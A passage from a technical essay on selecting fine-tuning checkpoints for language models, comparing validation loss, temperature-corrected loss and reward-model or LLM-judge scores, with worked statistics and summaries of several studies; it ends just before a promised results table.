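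The high perplexity comes largely from sharper predictions. On the full original texts, hyperfitting raised the smaller Llama's average probability for its top token from 48% to 74%. In one news text, the word after "Manchester" is "City". Before hyperfitting, the model gave "United" 42% and "City" 21%; afterwards it gave them 93% and 2%. The loss on "City" rose from 1.6 to 3.9, though either club would have made a sensible continuation. Perplexity rose much less on multiple-choice exam questions, from 8.7 to 12.1 for the same model. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that exam questions leave less freedom in wording, which fits the explanation that perplexity rises because a text often has several good continuations.

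It is less clear how far this carries over to choosing an SFT checkpoint. Much of the gain is over a weak baseline, because pretrained models repeat themselves under greedy decoding. With nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, the original Llama reached 38.5%. The hyperfitted model scored 4.4 points higher, but that difference is about the size of the sampling error, even if all 900 judgments behind each figure were independent. The two were level on texts of 128 tokens. The researchers also compared only the start and end of training, and the validation loss rose from the beginning, so their results don't show how a model at a minimum of the loss would have compared with later ones.

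The choice of training passages also mattered, though nobody has explained why. Hyperfitting the same Llama on news gave an average rating of 66%, compared with 41% for fiction. Hyperfitting also lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, from 65.4% to 58.9% without worked examples, though DeepSeek lost only about two points.

Hyperfitting changes the order of a model's candidate tokens as well as its confidence, so it isn't equivalent to lowering the temperature. When Li and colleagues tested this with TinyLlama, the hyperfitted model's top choice differed from the original's at 43% of steps. They also lowered the original model's temperature to about 0.59, where its uncertainty matched the hyperfitted model's, and found that it still repeated 60% of its word pairs, compared with 14% after hyperfitting. This second result is less informative because it was close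 to guaranteed if they decoded greedily, since temperature never changes which token ranks first.

The reordering also depended on context. When Li and colleagues gave a fixed boost in the original model to the 500 tokens that hyperfitting had promoted most, repetition got worse. Hyperfitting doesn't always reduce repetition much. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, full hyperfitting reduced repeated word pairs only from 66% to 65%, although training a small set of added weights reduced them to 25%. Most of these measurements are based on word counts, without human judgments. Variety of wording usually peaked between epochs 80 and 140 out of 260, so by that measure the best checkpoint was usually neither the one with the lowest validation loss nor the last.

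### When a rising loss means harm

Ruan and colleagues use the term over-memorisation for a state in which test perplexity is high but test accuracy remains good. They found it with several models, dataset sizes and fine-tuning methods, and higher learning rates brought it on sooner. Their experiment on open-ended instructions is the closest to InstructGPT's situation. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 10,000 examples and had GPT-4o judge its answers, with a correction for length:

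| Epoch | Test perplexity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 2.95 | 7.6% |
| 3 | 3.23 | 10.3% |
| 6 | 6.67 | 11.6% |
| 8 | 12.65 | 10.1% |
| 10 | 21.88 | 10.8% |

Perplexity was lowest at epoch 1, when the win rate was about half of what it later became. In these results, the early rise in loss was therefore a misleading sign of answer quality. After epoch 3, the win rate varied within a point and a half while perplexity rose almost sevenfold.

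It might have left a mark elsewhere. For a closer look, Ruan and colleagues took a run on 100,000 mathematics examples and compared the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems similar to the training data, they scored 75.6% and 76.4%, which is no real difference. The later checkpoint's perplexity was about four and a half times as high. It also did worse in several other ways:

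- On six less familiar benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. Nearly half of the drop came from one of them, and on another the later checkpoint did better.
- The researchers added a harmless opening sentence to the GSM8K prompts, such as a promise to work through the problem together. The earlier checkpoint lost 1.5 points on average and the later one lost 4.
- A standard test for whether an example was in the training data, in which guessing scores 50, rose from 58.5 to 72.2. The later checkpoint therefore leaks more about its training data.
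- Repeated answers to the same question became more alike. A measure of distinct wording fell from 47.7 to 37.7, and similar drops appeared in Mistral and Gemma models.

The accuracy differences are small and come without error bars, so I'd put most weight on the loss of variety, which is large and appears in all three model families. This loss doesn't contradict the hyperfitting results, where variety meant fewer repeated words within one text, because a model can vary its words within a paragraph and still write nearly the same paragraph every time.

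Validation loss did carry some information about unfamiliar problems. In one run, the checkpoint with the lowest validation perplexity, from epoch 2, beat the one with the highest validation accuracy, from epoch 9, by 2.7 points on the less familiar benchmarks. There was no such difference with a second fine-tuning method. Ruan and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity is within some range, but they don't specify the range.

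### Telling overconfidence from damage

Researchers can test whether overconfidence explains a rise in loss by correcting each checkpoint's confidence before comparing losses. They split the held-out answers in half, find the temperature that gives the lowest loss on one half, and recompute the loss on the other half at that temperature. Fitting a temperature leaves the order of the candidate tokens unchanged, as *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes, so greedy answers stay the same. An overconfident model typically needs a temperature above 1.

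To apply this to the ten-token example, we can assume for simplicity that only two tokens are possible at each position, and fit each checkpoint's temperature to the ten tokens themselves. The early checkpoint's best temperature is about 0.84, and its loss stays at 0.65. The late checkpoint's best temperature is about 2.6, which lowers probabilities of 0.95 to 0.76 and raises the probability of 0.001 to 0.066. Its loss drops from 0.74 to 0.52, so it ranks first by loss as well as by the number of tokens it gets right.

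Some theoretical work supports correcting a model's confidence after choosing the checkpoint. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) analyses how strongly to regularize simple classifiers. Choosing the strength by error rate and then fitting a temperature gave the lowest test error and very good calibration. However, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) points out that a temperature fitted on one dataset transfers poorly to others. The held-out answers should therefore come from prompts like those users will send.

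If the corrected loss keeps falling through training, the rise in ordinary loss came mostly from excess confidence. If the corrected loss rises too, the result is harder to interpret, because the answers may still have improved. In the example with openings A and B, the later checkpoint opens badly a tenth as often as the early one, but the best temperature only lowers its loss from 1.26 to 0.91, still above the early checkpoint's 0.80. Similarly, hyperfitted models rank candidates in a different order, which no temperature can undo, yet people preferred their text.

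In a related check, Ruan and colleagues drew several answers to each GSM8K problem and had a reward model for mathematical reasoning choose the best. With three or more answers to choose from, the epoch-3 checkpoint beat the epoch-10 one. Raising the later checkpoint's temperature in steps up to 2.0 did not close the gap, so sharp probabilities alone didn't explain its lack of variety.

They also tried to prevent overconfidence, and the results suggest that it may be partly linked to the damage. They multiplied each token's training loss by one minus the probability the model gave that token, so tokens it already predicted confidently added little to the loss. After ten epochs, perplexity was less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning, and GSM8K accuracy was the same. Average accuracy on the less familiar benchmarks was 60.9%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, though more than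 half of that gain came from one benchmark.

If the corrected loss still rises, that is therefore a reason to test the answers directly, using unfamiliar prompts, slightly reworded prompts, and several samples per prompt. The test that should decide the choice of checkpoint depends on how the model will be used. A service that gives one greedy answer to familiar questions would lose little by keeping Ruan and colleagues' epoch-10 checkpoint, but a service that samples ten answers and keeps the best should use the epoch-3 checkpoint.

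## How reward scores are turned into a ranking of checkpoints

Validation loss can rise while a model's answers improve, so choosing a checkpoint requires testing the answers directly, and a reward model makes this practical. Neighbouring checkpoints are hard to rank, however, because they differ only slightly and the reward model often misjudges individual answers.

### The procedure

Suppose a run has left 16 checkpoints. Ranking them by reward score goes like this:

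1. Fix a set of prompts that neither the supervised run nor the reward model has trained on.
2. Have every checkpoint answer every prompt, with the decoding settings and length limit that users will get.
3. Run the reward model on each answer together with its prompt, and record the score.
4. Average the scores for each checkpoint.
5. Compare the leading checkpoints prompt by prompt, to see whether the gap between their averages is larger than chance would produce.
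6. Keep the checkpoint with the highest average.

To keep near-copies of training prompts out of the held-out set, Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both a training set and the matching validation set. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and took at most 200 prompts from each customer.

### Settings and costs

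The mix of prompts can determine which checkpoint ranks first. Suppose checkpoint B scores 0.3 higher than checkpoint A on writing tasks and 0.2 lower on factual questions. If 60% of the prompts are writing tasks and the rest are factual questions, B leads by 0.10 overall. If only 30% are writing tasks, B trails by 0.05. The mix should therefore match what users will ask.

Some prompt sets also give more reliable rankings than others. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked models with LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to evaluate answers. Prompts from Arena Hard, a set filtered from real users' requests, always gave rankings closer to human rankings than prompts from the older AlpacaEval did.

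Greedy decoding gives one repeatable answer per prompt, so the ranking has no sampling noise. But if users will get sampled answers, greedy answers don't show how often a checkpoint will give a bad answer by chance. The temperature can also change which checkpoint looks better.

The length limit matters most for checkpoints that ramble or fail to stop. InstructGPT's answers could be up to 1,000 tokens long. A much lower limit would cut off long answers, so the reward model would score fragments that users never see. A higher limit would let a checkpoint stuck in a loop use a lot of computing time.

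Scoring a checkpoint this way takes more computation than computing its loss, and how much more depends on the checkpoint's size. InstructGPT's demonstration validation set has 1,653 examples of about 440 tokens each, counting both the prompt and the reference answer. Computing the loss takes one pass over each example. Generating an answer as long as the average reference takes about 41 passes, one for each new token. These passes are small, but they can't run in parallel, so generation is slow. The 6-billion-parameter reward model then has to read the prompt and the generated answer. This adds about 3% to the arithmetic for a 175-billion-parameter checkpoint, but for a 1.3-billion-parameter one it takes more than four times as much arithmetic as computing the loss.

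### From single pairs to a ranking

InstructGPT's reward model agreed with labelers on about 72% of pairs, but others do much worse on hard material. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested how well reward models rank several answers to the same instruction. It measured this with Kendall correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The average was 0.13 for one dedicated reward model and 0.04 for another. Ignoring ties, 0.13 means the model ordered about 57% of pairs correctly.

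A reward model this unreliable can still rank checkpoints, because the errors partly cancel. Suppose people prefer checkpoint B's answer to checkpoint A's on 55% of prompts, and the reward model agrees with them on 70% of prompts, whichever answer they prefer. It scores B higher when people prefer B and it is right, and also when they prefer A and it is wrong:

$$0.55 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.30 = 0.52$$

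B still comes out ahead, but its margin over 50% has shrunk from five points to two. In general, if people prefer B on a share $q$ of prompts and the reward model agrees with them on a share $a$, it scores B higher on a share

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Any accuracy above 50% preserves the order, but lower accuracy makes the margin smaller, so detecting it takes more prompts. With $n$ prompts, a share near one half has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A margin of two points equals two standard errors when $n$ is 2,500, and the reward model then puts the two checkpoints in the right order about 98% of the time.

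| Agreement with people | Share of prompts on which B scores higher | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 50.7% | about 20,400 |
| 70% | 52% | 2,500 |
| 80% | 53% | about 1,100 |
| 100% | 55% | 400 |

Even the 57% row is affordable, since each extra prompt costs only computing time.

The calculation assumes that the reward model's errors don't depend on which checkpoint wrote the answer. Suppose instead that the reward model is right 75% of the time when people prefer A but only 65% of the time when they prefer B. Its overall accuracy is still about 70%, but it now scores B higher on only 47% of prompts, which reverses the ranking. Adding prompts only makes the wrong result look more certain. A later section covers what causes such errors.

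### How much noise the average contains

When checkpoints are ranked by average raw score, the difference between two averages may also be due to chance. The standard error of that difference is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences between the two checkpoints' scores and $n$ is the number of prompts.

Suppose B's average is 0.05 higher than A's and $s$ is 1.2. (These figures are invented because Ouyang and colleagues don't publish theirs.) On the 1,653 prompts of InstructGPT's demonstration validation set, the standard error is 0.030, so the lead is only 1.7 standard errors, which isn't quite enough to rule out chance. On the 17,887 prompts of the comparison validation set, the standard error is 0.009, and the same lead is more than five standard errors.

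Using the same prompts for both checkpoints makes a large difference. Some prompts get high scores from any competent model and others get low ones, and subtracting prompt by prompt removes much of this variation. If each checkpoint's scores have a standard deviation of $v$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$, then

$$s^2 = 2v^2(1-\rho)$$

With $v = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.68$, this gives the 1.2 used above. If the two checkpoints had answered different prompts, the correlation would be zero and $s$ would be 2.1. Getting the same precision would then take about three times as many prompts.

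When the answers are sampled, a researcher can also draw several per prompt, but adding new prompts usually reduces the standard error more. Suppose half of the variance in the differences comes from the prompts and half from sampling. Four answers to each of 1,653 prompts would reduce the standard error from 0.030 to 0.023. The same number of answers spread over 6,612 prompts, one per prompt, would reduce it to 0.015.

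The real uncertainty is larger than these formulas give, partly because prompts are clustered by customer. If each customer contributes 28 prompts, the InstructGPT average, and score differences on the same customer's prompts have a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error grows by about half, from 0.009 to 0.014.

Picking the highest of many noisy averages also favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. If all 16 checkpoints were equally good, the highest average would still exceed the typical one by about 0.037 on 1,653 prompts, or 0.011 on 17,887. The winner's score is therefore biased upwards. Scoring the winner and the final checkpoint on fresh prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the gap between them.

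### Mean score or win rate

Researchers can also count how often one checkpoint's answer scores higher than another's. This can give a different ranking from the mean. Suppose checkpoints A and B answer ten prompts, and B scores 4 points higher than A on one prompt and 0.2 lower on the other nine. B's mean is 0.22 higher, but B scores higher on only 10% of the prompts.

A compromise is to convert each score difference into a predicted preference, using the formula from the first section. A lead of 4 converts to a predicted 98% chance that people prefer B, and a deficit of 0.2 to a 45% chance. The average over the ten prompts is just over 50%. The same twenty scores therefore put B ahead by mean score, far behind by number of wins, and about level by predicted preference.

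In principle, predicted preference is closest to the human win rate. A huge lead on one prompt counts as at most one win, and a tiny lead hardly counts. But this method relies on the reward model's probabilities being about right, and Huang and colleagues found that they were only loosely so. The mean is better at exposing rare disasters. If A's answer to that one prompt was gibberish, the person choosing a checkpoint would want to know, even though A was slightly better everywhere else.

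Gao and colleagues studied the same issue with LLM judges. When the judge scored each answer separately, the arithmetic mean was not always the best way to combine the scores. They also tested the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. With win-or-lose comparisons, its rankings were mostly the same as those based on each model's share of wins. Calculating all these measures from one set of scores requires no extra scoring. When the resulting rankings differ, it's worth reading the answers with the largest score differences.

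### How well reward models rank whole models

The most direct evidence on this comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). They collected 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The votes covered 20 well-known models. For each reward model, Frick and colleagues measured how often it matched the individual votes and how closely its ranking of the 20 models matched the ranking from the votes.

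The table gives their results for seven reward models. Like Kendall's correlation, Spearman's is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The last column converts their Kendall figures into the number of model pairs, out of 190, ranked in the wrong order.

| Reward model | Votes matched | Spearman correlation | Pairs in wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 17 |
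| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 21 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 27 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 41 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 0.34 | 67 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 30 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 15 |

Accuracy on single pairs is a poor guide to how well a reward model ranks models. Of the seven reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched the fewest votes but produced the best ranking, while NaiveVerbosityModel matched more and produced by far the worst. NaiveVerbosityModel seems to be a baseline that picks the longer answer, since it matched only 6% of the votes in which people chose the shorter one. A model that habitually writes long answers gains from this preference on every prompt, so averaging can't remove the advantage.

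The best reward model for ranking is also not necessarily the best for training. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of the same language model, then had people compare the results. A reward model's accuracy at matching single votes was the best predictor of the trained model's quality, while its accuracy at ranking the 20 models predicted almost nothing. Nine reward models is a small sample, but someone choosing checkpoints should probably look at the ranking figures instead of the headline accuracy.

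LLM judges did about as well as the best reward models in the same test. With one set of instructions, for example, GPT-4o matched 67.7% of votes and put 13 pairs in the wrong order. Studies of LLM judges are therefore relevant here, although LLM judges, unlike reward models, are not usually trained on people's comparisons to judge responses.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLM judges evaluate 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine models. They had predicted that the judges would often disagree with individual votes but still rank the models much as people did, with a median Kendall correlation above 0.8, but the median was 0.67. The two best judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, put 2 of the 36 model pairs in the wrong order, while the worst, GPT-6 Luna, got 15 wrong. Nine models are too few for the rankings alone to show whether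 a judge's errors were random or systematic.

Their test of sample size used 23 pairs of models between which people had a clear preference, and measured how many verdicts a judge needed to pick the human favourite at least 95% of the time. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs. Eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. GPT-6 Luna missed the 95% threshold on 16 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

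The good judges needed fewer verdicts than people, although an imperfect judge should need more according to the formula above. One explanation is that a judge is more consistent than voters, whose tastes differ. In an extreme case, 55% of voters prefer model B's answer on every prompt and the judge always picks B. The judge matches only 55% of votes, but it ranks the two models correctly after one prompt. Its errors depend on which model wrote the answer, but they favour the better model. This may also be why Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked models so well despite its low accuracy. The calculation with independent errors is therefore a useful baseline, but it can be too pessimistic, and it is too optimistic if the errors favour the worse checkpoint.

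Other results depend heavily on the task and the judge. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, reports Spearman correlations between judges and human panels of typically 0.35 or lower, and changing the judge often reordered the models. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) found that LLaMA-3-70B, as the only judge, ranked itself and a related fine-tuned model in the top two. Combining many judges gave a 95% correlation with Chatbot Arena.

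A sample of human votes can show whether such errors are present, and can partly correct them. Let $p$ be the share of prompts on which the reward model scores B higher. If it is right with probability $t_B$ when people prefer B and $t_A$ when they prefer A, the true share is

$$q = \frac{p + t_A - 1}{t_A + t_B - 1}$$

In the earlier example, where $p$ was 47%, this gives $(0.47 + 0.75 - 1)/(0.75 + 0.65 - 1)$, or 55%, which puts B ahead again. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tests a corrected estimate that also relies on human-labelled data. On Chatbot Arena votes, it brought the bias in estimated win rates close to zero. With 40% of the data set aside for calibration, it recovered the models' ranking better than the uncorrected estimate did.

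However, the correction may require separate human votes for each pair of checkpoints, and dividing by 0.4 multiplies the noise in $p$ by 2.5. It therefore makes more sense to use the correction on the top two or three checkpoints than on every checkpoint in a run.

### Neighbouring checkpoints

None of these studies ranks successive checkpoints of a single run. The models on Chatbot Arena come from many companies and differ a lot in quality, so most pairs are easy to order, and the correlation can be high despite mistakes on pairs that are close in quality.

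Gao and colleagues tested this by recalculating the Kendall correlation using only pairs of models with close human ratings. They excluded pairs whose ratings had overlapping confidence intervals, since people couldn't reliably separate those either. Agreement with people dropped sharply as the gap between models narrowed, even for judges that had done very well on the full list. The researchers cite checkpoints fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as a common case where this matters.

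Frick and colleagues trained nine models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers to the same 8,000 prompts, changing only the reward model that sorted the answers. After 12,190 human votes, the models' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, with margins of error of about 10 points either way. The lowest four scores were within 4 points of one another.

On the Arena's scale, a 44-point lead means winning about 56% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. A reward model with 70% accuracy and independent errors would need about 1,600 prompts to separate the best of the nine models from the worst, which are 44 points apart, but about 30,000 to separate two models 10 points apart. Checkpoints from adjacent epochs could easily differ by less than 10 points.

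Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and often produce similar answers, so their scores should be more strongly correlated than those of checkpoints further apart. If the correlation in the earlier example rose from 0.68 to 0.92, the standard deviation of the differences would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and a gap of 0.025 would be as easy to detect as a gap of 0.05 was before. Many of the reward model's biases should also cancel, because they affect the scores of two checkpoints with the same style about equally. These biases matter more when comparing an early checkpoint with a late one, because their styles have had time to diverge.

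Checkpoint quality tends to change gradually over a run, so a researcher can plot the scores against training time and look for the highest-scoring region instead of a single peak. If several neighbouring checkpoints score within two standard errors of one another, choosing the wrong one probably makes little difference to quality.

### Training the reward model first

A team can't use reward scores to select its first supervised model, because an ordinary reward model needs answers from an earlier model to train on. OpenAI trained its reward model mostly on rankings of answers from earlier supervised models, then used the scores to choose the supervised models it reported.

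This order helps because the answers to be scored resemble the reward model's training data. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* that reward models trained on human comparisons often do badly on unfamiliar material. In their tests, leading reward models picked the preferred answer in only 54.8% of comparisons on science and technical tasks and 57.9% on creative writing.

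Their own reward model reached 81.0% and 85.5%. It was trained first to tell whether two answers came from the same language model, then on human rankings. Once trained, it scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. This brings back some of the dependence on references that makes validation loss misleading, though the comparison isn't word by word.

The difficulty of the training comparisons also matters. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each from the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues. One set contained the comparisons on which labelers agreed most, another those on which they agreed least, a third covered the full range of agreement, and the fourth was random. In one contentious case, 22 labelers split evenly between two summaries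 of a post about a road trip.

The reward model trained on the full range was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on the most contentious pairs was clearly the worst. The researchers suggest that reward models learn only superficial signs of quality from very easy comparisons. This is a reason to include some close comparisons, such as two answers from the same model, when training a reward model to rank neighbouring checkpoints.

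If the earlier supervised model trained for two epochs and the new run lasts sixteen, the late checkpoints may write in ways that were rare in the reward model's training data. Ouyang and colleagues address a similar problem in reinforcement learning by collecting new comparisons on answers from the current best model and training a new reward model on them. For checkpoint selection, a few hundred human comparisons between an early and a late checkpoint would show whether the reward model needs to be retrained.

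## Experiments that compare selection rules

Generating and scoring answers from every checkpoint takes much more computation than calculating a loss, so it should lead to a better choice. Several studies have tested this kind of claim by applying two or more measures to the same models. Only one of those described here, from 2023, used reward scores. The 2026 studies measure how well models perform tasks such as solving mathematics problems, rather than which answers people prefer. They are good evidence about validation loss and the final checkpoint, but only indirect evidence about reward scores.

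### Reward scores and validation loss

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant, posted its results in April 2023 in an unfinished document titled *Report (draft)*. The training team had rated answers from its fine-tuned models and found that accuracy on held-out data was a poor guide to their quality. It then trained two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and used their scores as a substitute for human ratings. The draft gives these Spearman correlations:

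| | Validation loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | −0.95 | |
| Score from the 6.9-billion reward model | +0.62 | −0.50 |
| Score from the 1.4-billion reward model | +0.26 | −0.19 |

The two reward models' scores had a correlation of 0.88. The positive correlations with loss mean that models with higher loss tended to get higher reward scores.

The draft doesn't state how many models the correlations cover, but the six published values are consistent with eight. With eight models and no ties, every possible Spearman correlation is a multiple of 1/42, and each published value is such a multiple, rounded (0.62 is 26/42, for example). Neither seven nor nine models would produce these values. If there were eight models, neither correlation between loss and reward score is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.74.

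The gap between 0.62 and 0.26 also shows how sensitive these correlations are to small changes in ranking. Two rankings of eight models correlate at 0.88 if one model moves two places and two pairs of neighbours swap. Differences about that small between the reward models' rankings more than halved the correlation with loss.

A more basic problem is that the team fine-tuned pretrained models from the Pythia and Llama families, which split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token are not directly comparable. Suppose two models give a reference answer the same total probability, with a negative logarithm of 120. If one model splits the answer into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their losses per token are 1.20 and 1.00, although they predict the answer equally well. This can't happen when choosing between checkpoints from a single run, because they all split text the same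 way.

O'Neill and colleagues found that mixing model families can weaken the correlation between loss and answer quality. Before any fine-tuning, they compared the losses of nine pretrained models with the grades GPT-5.5 gave the models' answers on four customer tasks. Within the Qwen family and within the Llama family, lower loss went with better grades on every task. Across both families, the correlation was only −0.35, because on some tasks Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of the same size but got worse grades. OpenAssistant's positive correlations could have arisen in a similar way, even if loss ranked the checkpoints within each run well.

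Even a strong correlation here wouldn't show which of the two measures was right. The draft treats the reward score as a human rating, which assumes that it ranks models as people do, but includes none of the team's own ratings to check this. It also doesn't compare any selected model with a final checkpoint.

### What choosing by loss costs

The evidence against validation loss is stronger. An early example after InstructGPT was *LIMA* (2023). According to *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues found in that work that perplexity on held-out answers rose during fine-tuning while the quality of the generated answers kept improving. They therefore chose checkpoints using a small development set of held-out prompts reserved for such decisions.

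In the 15-epoch Mistral run from *Instruct-SkillMix* described earlier, the researchers kept the epoch-11 checkpoint for its win rate on held-out instructions. It scored 29.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark of 805 prompts on which a language model judges the answers. Choosing by lowest loss would have selected the epoch-2 checkpoint, which scored 16.5%.

A gap of 13 points on 805 prompts is far too large to be chance, but the choice of epoch 11 is less certain. Judging all 15 checkpoints took just under twice as many judge calls as one AlpacaEval test, or a little over 100 held-out instructions per checkpoint if each answer needed one call. With that many instructions, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of more than four points. That is precise enough to reject epoch 2, but not to reliably separate epoch 11 from epochs 10 and 12.

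This experiment is fairly close to selection by reward score because it uses a model's ratings of open-ended answers as a proxy for human preferences. Loss misranked two checkpoints of the same run, at least according to the model judge's ratings. However, the selection rule and the benchmark both used win rates from a model judge, so a checkpoint that happened to suit such judges would have had an advantage in both.

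*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* uses questions with right or wrong answers, so its results don't depend on taste. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The training data covered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from several articles, with one to four demonstrations per question from a much larger model. For each amount of data, they ran separate training runs of three, five and seven epochs. After every epoch, they tested the model on 3,000 other questions, with one attempt at each, and calculated validation loss on demonstrations for 818 further tasks.

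The table shows the percentage of the 3,000 questions answered correctly:

| Demonstrations per question | Epochs in run | After epoch 1 | Best epoch | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 44.5 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 44.9 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 47.6 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 51.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 48.0 | 51.8 | 50.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 48.7 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
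| 3 | 5 | 48.5 | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 7 | 48.6 | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 50.7 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 49.6 | 53.4 | 52.3 |
| 4 | 7 | 50.0 | 53.9 | 53.9 |

The researchers logged validation loss in 11 of the 12 runs, and in 10 of those the epoch-1 checkpoint had the lowest loss. The lowest-loss checkpoint scored between 2.1 and 6.7 points below the best checkpoint, with a median gap of 3.9.

These shortfalls are slightly overestimated, because the same 3,000 questions were used both to pick the best checkpoint and to measure it. The final checkpoint's score doesn't have this bias, because picking that checkpoint doesn't require a score. It beat the epoch-1 checkpoint in all 12 runs, by 3.9 points on average. The best checkpoint scored only 0.3 points higher than the final one on average, and each score has a margin of error of about ±1.8 points. Keeping the final checkpoint without testing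 any would therefore have avoided nearly all of the shortfall from choosing by validation loss.

Researchers still have to choose the length of the run. With one demonstration per question, the final score rose from 49.7% in the three-epoch run to 51.8% in the seven-epoch run, but with two demonstrations it fell from 51.7% to 50.9%. These differences may be due to chance, but they are as large as most differences between late checkpoints of a single run.

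Testing generated answers can also take a lot of computation. For ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the researchers saved 16 checkpoints in each of 15 runs and had every checkpoint attempt 96 tasks eight times, for a total of 184,320 attempts of up to 50 steps each. All 15 chosen checkpoints came from between epochs 5 and 8 of an eight-epoch run.

### Where loss ranks models well

O'Neill and colleagues based their more favourable view of validation loss on 224 models fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 200 held-out prompts from the task it was trained for, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers by criteria agreed with the customer. The correlation between loss and grade, calculated separately for each base model and fine-tuning method, ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, so lower loss went with better grades.

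They also calculated the correlation for each of the four datasets, which gives 16 correlations. Fourteen were negative, and the other two, each from eight models with very similar losses, were close to zero. The researchers had left out four runs at the highest learning rate whose answers often failed to end. Excluding such runs makes sense when judging normal ones, but it means the correlations don't show how well loss can be used to detect these failures.

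The result is compatible with the HotpotQA runs, because these models differed in learning rate and batch size and each saw its 5,000 training examples only once. A model that sees each example once has less opportunity to become overconfident about its training data, and such overconfidence is one of the main reasons loss rises while answers improve. Loss can therefore be a good way to choose a learning rate for one-epoch runs but a bad way to choose between epochs 1 and 5 of a longer run.

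The training data probably helped too. A model drafted each reference answer, an evaluator graded it and explained what was wrong, and the model revised the draft until it passed. O'Neill and colleagues then used the same evaluation to grade the fine-tuned models. Every reference was therefore a good answer by the test's standard, and the references contradicted one another less than answers written by 40 contractors would. Learning to predict such references is nearly the same as learning to do the task.

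O'Neill and colleagues also varied the number of epochs. Validation loss started to rise after about two epochs, and further training did not improve the grades. Ouyang and colleagues reported the opposite for InstructGPT. Further training also made O'Neill and colleagues' models worse at following general instructions. Adding new examples lowered the loss but didn't make it worthwhile to train for more than about two epochs. On these tasks, stopping when the loss began to rise would have preserved more of the model's general ability without lowering its grades.

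Whether a rising validation loss is misleading depends on the data and the task, and the loss curve alone isn't enough to tell. A check that takes little compute is to generate answers from the checkpoint with the lowest loss and from the final checkpoint, then compare the answers.

### Three separate comparisons

Chang and colleagues designed their study to separate claims that such experiments tend to mix. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on just under 3,000 examples per task. Most runs lasted about three epochs and some about nine. They used greedy decoding for every model and measured its quality by its accuracy on test questions.

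They compared selection by validation loss with two other rules:

- Generated accuracy keeps the checkpoint that answers the most held-out questions correctly.
- Checkpoint agreement needs no reference answers. For each held-out question, it finds the answer that the run's checkpoints gave most often, and it keeps the checkpoint that gives these common answers most often. If five checkpoints answer 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, the three that answered 12 each get a point.

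Write $A(r)$ for the test accuracy of the checkpoint that rule $r$ keeps, and $A(\text{final})$ and $A(\text{loss})$ for the accuracy of the final checkpoint and of the one with the lowest loss. The first two comparisons are

$$G_r = A(r) - A(\text{final}), \qquad H_r = A(r) - A(\text{loss})$$

The third is the improvement in a rule's choices when the number of held-out examples increases from 32 to the full set. The full set has a little over 300 examples for mathematics and 1,024 for commonsense questions. This table gives the results in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

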